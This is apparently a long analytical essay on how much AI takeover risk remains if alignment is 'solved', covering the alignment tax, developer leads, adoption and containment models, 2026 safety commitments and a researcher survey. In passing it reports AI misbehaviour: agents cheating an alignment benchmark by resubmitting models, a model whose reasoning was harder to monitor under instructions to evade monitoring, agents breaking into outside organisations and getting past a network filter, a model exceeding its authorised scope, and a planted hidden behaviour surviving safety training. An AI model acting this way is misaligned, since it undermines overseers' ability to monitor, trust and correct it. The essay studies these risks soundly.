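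Another experiment in the study came closer to a real handover. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve the alignment of an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the result scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. The hand-over argument depends on this kind of success at every step, but this step was small, as the two models scored 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI capability. The early version of Opus also already had some training on alignment data, and Sonnet was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the final score. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a version of the paper with a more cautious title, adds that the finding "does not directly apply to overall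 alignment".

The main experiments also provide a little evidence about honesty. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. They caution that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

The agents had benchmarks, which may not exist for new or rare failures. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reported that its pre-release auditing had not revealed misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for the behaviours involved, but developers can add such tests only once they know what to look for.

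A new model can also be better aligned than its predecessor but harder to check. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. However, its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works, was harder to monitor. OpenAI says the evidence comes largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, so the finding doesn't show that Astra was secretly misaligned. It does suggest that a way of checking one generation may work less well on the next, which would also make it harder to confirm that an improvement in alignment scores is genuine.

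Later models may be even harder to monitor. Fortune (2026) reports that several AI safety experts feared Astra's architecture would set a precedent, and that other companies would extend the technique until humans could not follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, argued that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't. This outcome depends on what companies choose to do, and an industry standard of the kind he proposed could prevent it.

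### Stating the systems and the period

A forecaster who gives a period in years leaves unspecified how many generations of systems it covers. If developers produce one generation a year, a ten-year period contains ten handovers. If AI research accelerates and a new generation arrives every three months, the same period contains forty. With a constant 2% risk of takeover per handover, the total risk is about 18% in the slower case and 55% in the faster one.

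The condition and the catastrophe should also cover the same period. Someone who assumes no takeover before 2050 but counts catastrophes up to 2100 has to include takeovers between 2050 and 2100. Christiano's published estimates make this easier to see by separating early takeovers from later ones. The condition is ambiguous if an estimate specifies neither a generation of systems nor a period.

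## What the solution costs

The alignment tax is the extra money or time that an aligned system requires, or the capability it loses. It affects the residual risk because an alignment method won't prevent many catastrophes if its tax is too high for developers to use it. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes the two extremes. If there is no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one and takes no more money or time to build, so nobody has a reason to build the unaligned kind. If the tax is as high as possible, aligning a system destroys all its usefulness, so a developer has to choose between an unaligned system and no system at all. Anyone who takes alignment as solved is assuming a tax somewhere between these extremes, and their risk estimate depends on how high they assume it is.

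### Forms of the tax

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* divides the burden of aligning a model into development costs, delay and lost performance. Development costs include researchers' time, computing power and pay for the people who judge a model's answers. For InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, the post's guess is 5–20% of the cost of developing GPT-3. Delay is the time between having a trained model and having one aligned enough to release. It was about nine months for GPT-3, and OpenAI later reduced it to about three by reusing data and code.

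Lost performance is harder to price. The post suggests asking how much extra computing power the aligned model needs to do as well as the unaligned one. If it always has to write two answers and pick the better one, the tax is 100%. If it has to write four answers on a tenth of its tasks, the tax is 30%. (The post gives 40%, but this includes the first answer, which an unaligned model would also have to write.)

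Human oversight continues to slow developers down after a model's release. The time that Claude sessions spend waiting for human input gives some idea of how much faster a developer could go without it. Some of that waiting has nothing to do with safety, since sometimes the user hasn't decided what to ask for next.

How much a tax matters depends on the competition. Where several companies sell similar models, even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, according to the post, because customers can easily switch. OpenAI released its image generator DALL·E 2 with more restrictions than Stable Diffusion or Midjourney, and fewer people adopted it, although the three also differed in other ways. An AI system that does alignment research has no customers who might switch, so developers might accept one that needs ten or even a hundred times the computing power. They would still care about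 delay, because alignment research has to keep up with the systems it is meant to align.

The tax can also be negative. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that people preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. Customers want a model that does what they ask, so a developer may profit from intent alignment. A value-aligned model would sometimes refuse, and customers are less likely to pay for a model that does. A forecaster who assumes value alignment should therefore probably expect a higher tax.

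### Lowering the tax, or paying it

Christiano distinguishes two ways to get developers to use an alignment method, which are to lower the alignment tax and to make developers more willing to accept it. Researchers can lower the tax by making existing algorithms easier to align or by advancing those already easy to align. For the second way, EA Forum's *Alignment tax* mentions persuading individual actors and helping groups to coordinate. If a method causes a six-month delay and a developer will accept only three months, researchers could halve the delay or somebody could persuade the developer to accept all six.

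A single research group could lower the alignment tax for every developer who gets its method, including the reckless ones. Persuading developers to accept the tax has to work on each one separately, and some will agree only if their rivals do, which is why coordination matters.

It also matters whether developers pay once or repeatedly. If researchers found a method that worked at every level of capability, the main cost would be finding it, and they would need to raise enough money in time. Otherwise, each generation of systems needs new alignment work. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* supposes that this work normally costs 1% as much as developing the new system. Even if using aligned AI made the work 11 times as expensive, a 1,000% tax, it would still cost only 11% as much as developing the system. Performance taxes are dangerous because they compound. If each generation needs 10%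 more computing power than it otherwise would, and passes that inefficiency on to the next, the fifth generation needs 61% more.

### A four-month lead

Suppose one developer is four months ahead of its only rival, and aligning its next system takes two months. If the rival does no alignment work, the leader still releases its system two months before the rival has one as capable. If alignment takes twelve months, the rival gets there eight months earlier. The leader keeps its full four months if the rival also spends twelve months on alignment. In general,

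remaining lead = initial lead − leader's delay + rival's delay

If alignment work delays a leader with a four-month lead by twelve months, the leader stays ahead only if its rival delays by more than eight months. If several rivals are four months behind, all of them have to delay that long, because any one that doesn't can overtake the leader.

Repeated delays can use up a lead that a single delay would only shorten. A developer that starts four months ahead and loses two months aligning each generation has no lead after the second generation and is behind after the third. This assumes the developer can't start building the next system until it has aligned the current one. If it can do both at once, the delays don't accumulate.

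The four months in this example match an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It found that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, Epoch took the best open model and looked for the last date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. This test is generous to open models, because one counts as having caught up if it wins just 5% of the comparisons Epoch generated by resampling the benchmark scores. If the open model has to have the higher score, the lag is six months.

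The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity in October 2026, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest. A leader facing a five-month tax would lose its lead if the true lag were four months, but would stay a month or two ahead if it were six or seven.

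These figures compare open models with the best closed model from any company, so they don't measure one company's lead over its nearest competitor. The closed developers seem to be much closer to each other. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 came out between February and April 2026, and Epoch scored them within about half a point of each other, well inside the margin of error. But leading companies don't always release their best models, so a company's real lead could be longer than the gap between released models.

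The lag also doesn't show how long a rival would take to catch up if the leader stopped, because a rival that learns from the leader's products might slow down too. A model that is behind can still be dangerous. Epoch reports that GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on its cybersecurity index, could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

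A developer doesn't need what Carlsmith calls fully competitive safety, with a safety tax close to zero, if its lead is large enough to cover the delay. But if leads among closed developers are only weeks long, a two-month delay may be too long for a company to accept on its own.

### What researchers have measured

Early measurements of the tax were encouraging. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) tested models of up to 52 billion parameters with and without a prompt containing 14 example conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. On two programming tests, the prompt made small models worse but the two largest noticeably better. On Lambada, a language test, it caused a small loss that didn't depend much on model size. A prompt is a very light form of alignment, and Askell and colleagues warned that more intensive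 methods might still reduce performance.

Ouyang and colleagues tested a more intensive method, training on human feedback. Their first version of InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several tests of question answering and translation. Mixing some of the original type of training back in narrowed the gap on every test, and the model did better than GPT-3 on one but remained behind on others. The final training run for the largest model used less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

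More recent work on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, found much larger losses. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained an open model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests. In one set of examples, DirectRefusal, the model thinks briefly and refuses, while in the other, SafeChain, it reasons at length first. The paper measured the model's accuracy on three mathematics and science tests, and how often it gave a harmful answer to 1,000 harmful questions.

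| Model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After safety training with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After safety training with DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Huang and colleagues found that safety training with DirectRefusal removed nearly all the harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before its reasoning training. The safety training took only about ten minutes on eight processors, so the tax would have looked negligible if they had reported only computing time.

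They also found that a model can lose capability without becoming safer. After training on SafeChain, another model, LIMO32B, scored eight points lower in science and gave harmful answers slightly more often. A DeepSeek model lost only one point. Huang and colleagues suspected that this was because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, which made them similar to what the trained model would have written itself.

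*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) supports that explanation. It describes rewriting the safety examples to resemble the target model's own output. Compared with ordinary training on the same data, this improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% for DirectRefusal and 21.2% for another dataset, while maintaining safety. Models also lost more reasoning ability when the examples were less like their own writing. So at least part of the tax that Huang and colleagues measured came from the choice of training data and was avoidable.

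Other researchers have tried changing the training itself. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) proposes restricting safety updates so they disturb general performance as little as possible. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic data to the model's initial training and reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities. It points out that developers are also more likely to adopt a method that is easy to implement, and this one needs no new algorithms.

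The size of the tax also depends on how researchers define it. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* subtracts the model's score after alignment from its score before, so an improvement counts as a negative tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) counts any improvement in reasoning as a tax of zero. If one model loses two points and another gains two, the average tax is zero if improvements count as negative and one point if they count as zero.

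### Why today's losses are weak evidence

Most of these experiments measure the cost of teaching a model to refuse harmful requests or be a polite assistant. The results are weak evidence about the cost of preventing a takeover, because a model could refuse every question about bombs and still seek power when it got the chance.

The measured losses could overstate that cost, because some came from badly matched training data, or understate it, because benchmark scores leave out oversight and testing. OpenAI cut the delay from nine months to three, but the delay may be longer for later systems, because current techniques may stop working on more capable ones.

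Benchmark losses are also hard to convert into lost time, which determines whether a developer keeps its lead. Epoch's figures allow a rough conversion. The gap between open and closed models averaged 8 points on its index, which corresponded to six months on the stricter test. A safety method that lowered a model's score by 4 points would then set its developer back about three months. But this conversion requires measuring the loss on the whole index, not just on three reasoning tests.

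Another approach is to ask how the cost changes with the size of the model. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, defines the alignment burden as the effort a given method needs to bring a given risk down to a fixed level. He models it as

B(N) = aN^α

where N is the model's size or capability and a and α are constants for that risk and method. If α is below 1, the burden grows more slowly than the model, so it takes up a shrinking share of a budget proportional to N. If α is above 1, the share grows without limit.

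Canale's estimates mostly support the optimists. In public data on small text classifiers, the computing power needed to make a model resist attacks grew with model size to the power of 0.60, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. In his own experiments on open models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the exponent was about zero for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky attitudes expressed by the models. His result for sycophancy was inconclusive. He also planted a hidden behaviour in the models. Training removed it quickly when he used his knowledge of what triggered it, but when he didn't, it survived safety training at four of the five model sizes.

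He makes no claim about the most advanced models, and he gives a reason to distrust extrapolation from small ones. If several problems have different exponents, the slow-growing ones can dominate the cost at first and hide a faster-growing one. Suppose aligning a small model takes 10% of its budget, with 9.9% spent on a common problem with an exponent of 0.5 and 0.1% on a rare problem with an exponent of 1.5. For a model 100 times larger, the total falls to 2% of the budget, and a developer who stopped measuring there would conclude that alignment takes a shrinking share. But at 10,000 times the total is back to 10%, and at a million times the rare problem alone takes the entire budget.

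### What developers gave up in 2026

Developers also paused training and shelved a release over safety problems in 2026, losses that benchmarks don't measure. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent got past a network filter during training and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training of its most capable models. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which, Reuters reported that month, had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

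Anthropic's models breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), the company said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It also reassigned engineers, so it presumably gave up some of their other work.

Any of these costs that would remain if the models were aligned is a cost of security rather than alignment. The shelved release is the clearest alignment cost, since the problem was the model's own behaviour. OpenAI also limited GPT-6 Astra's most powerful cyber tools to a small group of testers, but this is mainly a security cost, since OpenAI would still need to prevent misuse if the model were intent-aligned.

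The training pauses are harder to classify. Aligned agents wouldn't try to get past a network filter, so better alignment would have prevented some of the delay. But a company needs secure networks anyway to keep out thieves, and a misconfigured evaluation can lead even an obedient model to attack a real target it has been told is simulated.

These episodes are some evidence that leading developers will accept delays for the sake of safety. However, both companies had just had public failures, and a two-week pause uses up only about an eighth of a four-month lead, so the episodes don't show that either would accept a year's delay. The lack of a solution to alignment also causes delays like these. A good method might make such pauses unnecessary, in which case the time saved would reduce the method's tax.

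### How an unstated cost changes the estimate

The cost of alignment matters most if "solved" means that a working method is known, because developers may still decide not to use it. If "solved" means that the systems in use are aligned, their developers have already accepted the cost. If it means that there is no takeover, the condition already excludes takeovers by systems whose developers wouldn't accept the cost.

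In the earlier example, five of the 40 futures with a working method end in takeover and five in some other catastrophe, so the residual risk is 25%. Now suppose the method is cheap in 24 of the 40 and expensive in the other 16. Developers are more likely to skip an expensive method, so four of the five takeovers happen where it is expensive and one where it is cheap. The other catastrophes happen at the same rate in both groups, in three of the 24 futures and two of the 16.

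A forecaster who takes "solved" to mean that a cheap method exists is considering only the 24 futures with such a method, and will report a residual risk of 4/24, or about 17%. Their estimate of takeover risk is only 1/24, or about 4%, compared with 12.5% across all 40 futures. Their assumption excludes most of the risk from developers who won't pay for an expensive method. Someone with the same beliefs who pictures an expensive method will report a residual risk of 6/16, or 37.5%.

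A cheap method might also make other catastrophes more likely, because more people could afford obedient AI and some would misuse it. If four more of the 24 futures with a cheap method ended in such a catastrophe, the residual risk in those futures would be 8/24, or 33%, which is close to the figure for an expensive method. People who gave these two figures would nearly agree on the size of the risk but disagree about its cause, since most of it would come from takeover if the method were expensive and from people misusing aligned systems if it were cheap.

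## Who uses the solution

Even a cheap alignment method prevents an AI takeover only if the developers whose AI could take over use it. *Alignment is not all you need*, an essay posted on LessWrong, treats getting developers to use a method as a separate problem from alignment. It argues that the advantage of being first pushes developers to deploy quickly, so they might not properly apply even a known method. National laws can't fully fix this, because developers in several countries are working on the most capable models, and global agreements take a long time.

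The essay argues that a seizure of power and a gradual loss of human influence would still be possible even if the world somehow agreed to deploy only intent-aligned systems. A forecaster who assumes that every developer uses the method can therefore leave out of the risk estimate only the takeovers that would result from developers not using it.

### Why a known method might go unused

One reader of the essay replied that adoption would be the easy part. An organisation with a working method has as much reason to use it as it had to look for it, since without it the organisation would lose control of its own AI. This argument is most convincing for the company that did the research. Other developers may never learn of the method, for instance because the company keeps it secret to stay ahead.

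Even public knowledge can take decades to change what people do. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) gives the example of MD5, a technique for checking that nobody has tampered with a file. Researchers knew of its weaknesses in 1996 and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020.

Developers may also apply the method badly, and a half-applied method could be more dangerous than none. The talk *Sociotechnical AI safety* describes a "ditch of danger" between poor alignment and good alignment. Nobody wants to deploy a very badly aligned system, because it isn't useful. A somewhat better aligned one does many useful things, so developers have a huge incentive to deploy it, although they don't know how it works and can't yet trust it.

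Some developers will decline to use the method because of its cost, as some respondents to surveys about AI risk expected. The speaker in *Sociotechnical AI safety* imagines earning a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With eight billion people alive, that is 8,000 deaths on average, but the developer bears almost none of that harm. So the reader's argument fails for developers who think losing control is very unlikely, and for anyone who wants a catastrophe. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warns that if a recipe for rogue AI became generally available, one or a few genocidal people would be enough to cause a catastrophe, even if everyone else knew how to build safe systems.

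Someone can steal or copy an aligned model and train the alignment out of it. A comment on *If we solve alignment do we die anyway* points out that people can easily turn an open value-aligned model into one that simply obeys, with little loss of capability. Esvelt's work on pandemic agents suggests that such retraining can be cheap. If the retrained model does what its new owner wants, the danger is misuse, but careless retraining could also give it goals nobody intended. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) recommends strong security around model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that reckless actors can't steal them. It also suggests licensing, with regulators able to block deployments that are too risky.

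### Four levels of adoption

A forecaster who assumes that developers adopt the solution could have any of four levels in mind:

- The leading developer uses it.
- All frontier developers use it, meaning those with the most capable models.
- Everyone able to build a dangerous system uses it. This adds developers a few months behind the frontier, secret government projects and anyone with a stolen model.
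- Everyone uses it permanently, including developers who don't exist yet.

A simple model shows how much the level matters. Suppose n developers stay outside, and each has a chance p of producing a dangerous misaligned system. If one does, aligned systems and the people using them stop it with chance d. A single outsider then causes a takeover with probability p(1 − d). If the outsiders are independent of each other, the chance that at least one of them causes a takeover is

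risk = 1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

With p = 0.1 and d = 0.5, the risk is 5% with one outsider and about 23% with five. If aligned systems stop 90% of the misaligned ones instead of half, the risk with five outsiders falls to about 5%, the same as with one outsider at d = 0.5. In the earlier example, five of the 40 futures with a working method ended in takeover. That is a risk of 12.5%, which corresponds to two or three outsiders at d = 0.5.

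Now suppose that ten developers can build a dangerous system and five of them are at the frontier.

| Who uses the method | Outsiders | Risk if d = 0.5 | Risk if d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leading developer | 9 | 37% | 9% |
| All frontier developers | 5 | 23% | 5% |
| Everyone able to build a dangerous system today | 0, then 5 newcomers | 0%, rising to 23% | 0%, rising to 5% |
| Everyone, permanently | 0 | 0% | 0% |

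In the table, the method is assumed to always work for those who use it, and d is the same in every row. But the defence would probably be weaker if only the leader had aligned systems, because aligned systems would then make up a smaller share of the world's AI.

The difference between the last two rows grows over time because computing power gets cheaper and techniques spread, which lets more people build a dangerous system. If five new outsiders appear every year for ten years, the risk reaches about 40% even when aligned systems stop 90% of misaligned ones. The risk approaches 100% as more outsiders appear, unless p falls or d rises.

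When the risk is small, it is roughly n × p × (1 − d). Halving the number of outsiders (n) therefore reduces the risk about as much as halving the chance that the defence fails (1 − d). Security and licensing reduce n, and better defences raise d.

### When the outsiders are not independent

The formula assumes that the outsiders' results are independent, which is false if they all start from the same open model. Suppose five outsiders do, so that either all of their systems are misaligned or none are. Each system still has a 10% chance of being misaligned, but if the defence has a separate 50% chance of stopping each misaligned system, the overall risk is about 10% instead of 23%.

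The defence may also have a single weakness that every misaligned system can exploit. Suppose d is 0.5 because the defence is equally likely to work against all of them or none of them. With five outsiders, the risk is then 20%, close to the formula's 23%. With fifty, the risk is 50%, but the formula gives 92%. So for a fixed p and d, treating related failures as independent can greatly overstate the risk from many outsiders.

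Other connections could make the risk higher than the formula gives. Defenders who can stop one misaligned system might be overwhelmed by five at once, in which case d falls as the number of outsiders grows. A failed takeover could instead lower the risk by frightening governments into shutting down the remaining outsiders. If one developer trains many systems and each has its own chance of being misaligned, n should be the number of systems rather than the number of developers.

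### Whether aligned systems can contain misaligned ones

People disagree about how large d is likely to be. A commenter suggested to Christiano that some firms might be properly concerned about takeover but many others wouldn't be. He replied that it was unclear whether a mix of cautious and incautious people would lead to a takeover. He was imagining a world with few new laws against AI, where developers sell their systems to police forces and armies, which use them to enforce the law and win wars against competitors who also have AI.

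The case for containment relies on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* explains that once alignment is solved, aligned AI can fight for control just as hard as rogue AI, so the result depends on each side's resources. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* similarly argues that the damage an unaligned agent can do depends on its relative power. North Korea, with its estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs, might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today it is a poor and isolated state. The essay predicts that if aligned superintelligences dominate, they will discover dangerous technologies first and leave time to prepare. It adds that very large attacks may be disproportionately hard. For example, killing a thousand people in one terrorist attack is much harder than killing the same number in many small ones.

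Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, applies this reasoning in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) to a forecast in which misaligned AI transforms the economy and then takes over. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's forests and fields with factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in our buildings by then.

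*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) argues more cautiously that defenders would have the advantage in many settings if good actors had most of the computing power and used it wisely. It predicts that AI will help cybersecurity defenders more than attackers in the long run, because AI could make bugs cheap to fix and let even a small hospital afford round-the-clock monitoring. Its claims about defending against biological weapons are more tentative.

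The North Korean example supports only part of the argument. Other countries have stopped North Korea from conquering its neighbours, but they haven't taken away its bombs. They rely partly on its leaders' wish to survive. A misaligned system with hidden copies of itself might survive retaliation, and a doomsday cult might not care about surviving.

An attacker can also choose where to attack. Barten and Martin (2025) point out in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* that victory in one domain may be enough for a takeover, however strong the defences are elsewhere. Suppose aligned systems would stop 95% of cyberattacks, 95% of robot attacks and 60% of attacks using engineered viruses. The average is about 83%, which with five outsiders gives a risk of about 8%. But attackers who know these figures will choose viruses, which raises the risk to more than 18%.

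Aligned systems may also face restrictions that misaligned ones ignore. As Barten and Martin explain, a private security company's AI might have few legal powers outside its clients' servers. A police AI could act only on its own territory and only after a crime, and an army's AI could start a war if it acted abroad. A rogue system could break into any server and hire people with stolen money. Defenders would also have advantages, including public trust and help from the authorities, and Barten and Martin consider the overall balance uncertain.

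Byrnes (2022) is more pessimistic in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, arguing that good AGIs would fail to stop bad ones in many scenarios, partly because people wouldn't trust the good ones enough. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* proposes that defensive AI needs broadly all the capabilities of the misaligned AI it defends against. If so, defenders have to build systems that would be just as dangerous if the alignment method failed, and may have to let them act faster than people can supervise. This could raise d, but it would also make the defenders rely more on the method and increase the risk of a gradual loss of human influence.

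*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* describes an exercise in Washington in which an AI went conspicuously rogue. The players shut down AI internationally, but this took a few months. By then a very capable system was hiding on a few computers, and most players agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone. The exercise shows what a room of experts considered plausible, but it provides little evidence about d, because the players had switched off every AI that might have competed with the rogue one.

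Hiding is also central to *If we solve alignment do we die anyway*. The concern is that somebody will tell an AGI to hide, build its own factories, improve itself and attack before anyone else does. The paper concludes that the world might survive a handful of AGIs controlled by a few governments, though not indefinitely. In the comments, one reader objects that if whoever attacks first wins so easily, a careful developer could use the same advantage to prevent anyone else from building a rival. Another doubts that attackers have such an advantage in most fields but makes an exception for biotechnology.

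Misaligned systems could take control without cooperating with each other. Carlsmith compares them to humans, who became the dominant species without any one group coordinating a takeover.

If most AI systems are aligned, they seem most likely to contain a rogue system when it has little computing power and people detect it early. I think the case for containment is much weaker for biological attacks, where a single failure could be irreversible, and for any period long enough to include many outsiders. Forecasters who rely on containment should say which attacks and what period they mean.

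### Commitments and laws in 2026

The evidence from 2026 mostly concerns frontier developers, and much of it is about what they have promised. In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy around published safety roadmaps and risk reports, and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. The commitment to pause is therefore weakest in a close race, when other developers are also most likely to skip safety work.

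OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) requires safeguards once a model reaches certain levels of dangerous capability. It also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules.

These frameworks commit the companies to safety measures, but a company can often meet those commitments by restricting access or improving security, without making the model better aligned. The frameworks are also voluntary, and the companies can change them.

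In September, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Later that month, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. The accord and the pledges provide for oversight and audits, but they don't require a particular alignment method. An auditor could find that a company wasn't using one, but this would help only if the company then had to act.

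The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to align AI. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act's preamble lists problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks that deserve attention. However, a provider could meet the duty without aligning a model, for example by limiting what it can do. The Act also mainly covers models that companies put on the EU market.

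American state laws focus more on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents. The framework must address risks including a model evading its developer's control, but each developer decides how. New York's RAISE Act, which also requires published safety protocols and incident reports, takes effect in January 2027. Britain has no equivalent, and the government's AI update of September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI.

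These measures are reasonable evidence that the leading American developers will do some safety work and let outsiders examine it, but weaker evidence that all of them would use a costly alignment method, since none clearly requires one. There is much less evidence about everyone else. The developer of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model capable of cyberattacks, did not sign the White House accord, and a law or an audit can't make someone who has downloaded such a model keep its safeguards. Permanent adoption would require rules that last through changes of government and reach developers in every country. The 2026 commitments fall far short of that.

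## What the surveys asked and what respondents assumed

Surveys of AI researchers usually ask for the total risk from AI, without supposing that anyone has solved alignment. Bensinger (2021), in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, came closer to asking for the remaining risk. He asked people who worked on AI safety to compare our future with that of a world that had put an enormous effort into alignment research. Respondents' comments show that they pictured that world in quite different ways.

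### Two questions about losing the future

In May 2021, Bensinger sent his survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. They were at OpenAI, DeepMind, the funder Open Philanthropy, two university research centres and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he worked himself, or had recently left OpenAI. The 44 who replied answered two questions:

1. How likely is it that the future will be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity doesn't do enough technical AI safety research?
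2. How likely is it that the future will be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them wanted or intended?

The median answers were 20% to the question about research and 30% to the question about misalignment. The means were about 30% and 40%.

To answer the research question, respondents needed to know how much research would have been enough. In a note, Bensinger told them to compare our future with that of a world that made a huge effort but was otherwise as similar to ours as possible. For example, the technology to run human minds on computers might let ten thousand top researchers work together on AI safety for 200 years of their own time, well before anyone built AGI, while somehow changing nothing else. He told respondents not to use a world in which God hands humanity a perfect program.

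He asked respondents to take our world and change one thing in it, which is imaging rather than conditioning. He also asked them to assume 200 years of research, without assuming that it succeeded. The researchers might still have no method that works, and one respondent mentioned that alignment might be impossible.

### What the gap between the answers measures

Of the 43 people who gave a single number for each question, 29 gave a higher number for misalignment, nine gave the same number twice, and five gave a higher number for research. (The other respondent gave ranges, 10–50% and 10–90%.) The misalignment answer was 10 percentage points higher on average, but the median gap was 5 points. Twelve people with gaps of 20 points or more account for most of the average.

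Bensinger had expected that some people might answer this way. Someone who thinks misalignment would remain a serious danger even after the huge effort should give a lower number for research than for misalignment. If they think there is a 30% chance that misalignment ruins the future, and that the effort would prevent two thirds of those cases, they should answer 20% for research and 30% for misalignment. The 10-point gap is the misalignment risk that would remain after the effort.

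The subtraction works only if the research prevents nothing except misalignment. Of the hundred futures described earlier, 20 end in takeover and ten in some other catastrophe. Suppose the effort would save 12 of the takeover futures and two of the others. The answers should then be 14% for research and 20% for misalignment, a gap of 6 points, even though eight takeover futures are still lost. In general,

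gap = misalignment futures still lost − other futures saved

This explains how the gap can be negative. A respondent who answered 73% for research and 70% for misalignment thought some AI dangers other than misalignment have technical solutions. Another, who answered 10% and 5%, thought a massive research effort might fix coordination failures, which could otherwise lead to nuclear war or leave the world unable to resist authoritarian rule.

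The eight futures that the effort fails to save might not end in takeover either. In some of them, AI systems might be aligned but a war might ruin the future instead. The gap also leaves out the eight other catastrophes that the research doesn't prevent. In this example, 16 of the hundred futures still end badly after the effort, so the remaining risk is 16%, nearly three times the gap. Nobody could work out that figure from the survey, because it didn't include a question about the total risk from AI.

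The answers set limits on how much of the misalignment risk could remain after the research effort. Someone who answered 20% and 30% thinks the effort would reduce the overall risk by at most 20 percentage points, so at least 10 points of the 30% misalignment risk must remain. All 30 could remain if the research would prevent only other kinds of catastrophe. Averaged over the 43 people, the lower and upper limits are about 11% and 40%. They hold only if everyone answered the questions as written, and the comments suggest that many did not.

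### Where respondents put a failure to use the research

The respondent who answered 10% and 12% explained that the people who build AGI might not follow the research, even if it solves the technical problems. This person took "solved" to mean that a method is known, and added two percentage points for the chance that developers don't use it.

Another respondent, who answered 26% and 66%, gave three reasons for the difference. The developer might implement the solution badly or not at all. Aligning a system might always make it somewhat less capable, so that competition leads to disaster. Or alignment might be impossible. Only some of the 40-point gap therefore comes from developers failing to adopt a solution, since there is no solution to adopt if alignment is impossible.

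A respondent who answered 20% and 50% thought work on deployment was very important but assumed that technical research excluded it. The respondent with the widest gap, who answered 20% and 90%, thought avoiding disaster would require both enough technical research and a major effort on a much broader set of problems.

But one person, who answered 68% and 63%, assumed that the research question covered failures to apply research, including cases where some people do enough safety research but others don't know about it, don't care or apply it incorrectly. The person who answered 10% and 12% was worried about the same failure but counted it only under misalignment. If everyone had read the research question as including these failures, the gap would contain none of the risk from them, however large people thought that risk was.

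### What else changes in the imagined world

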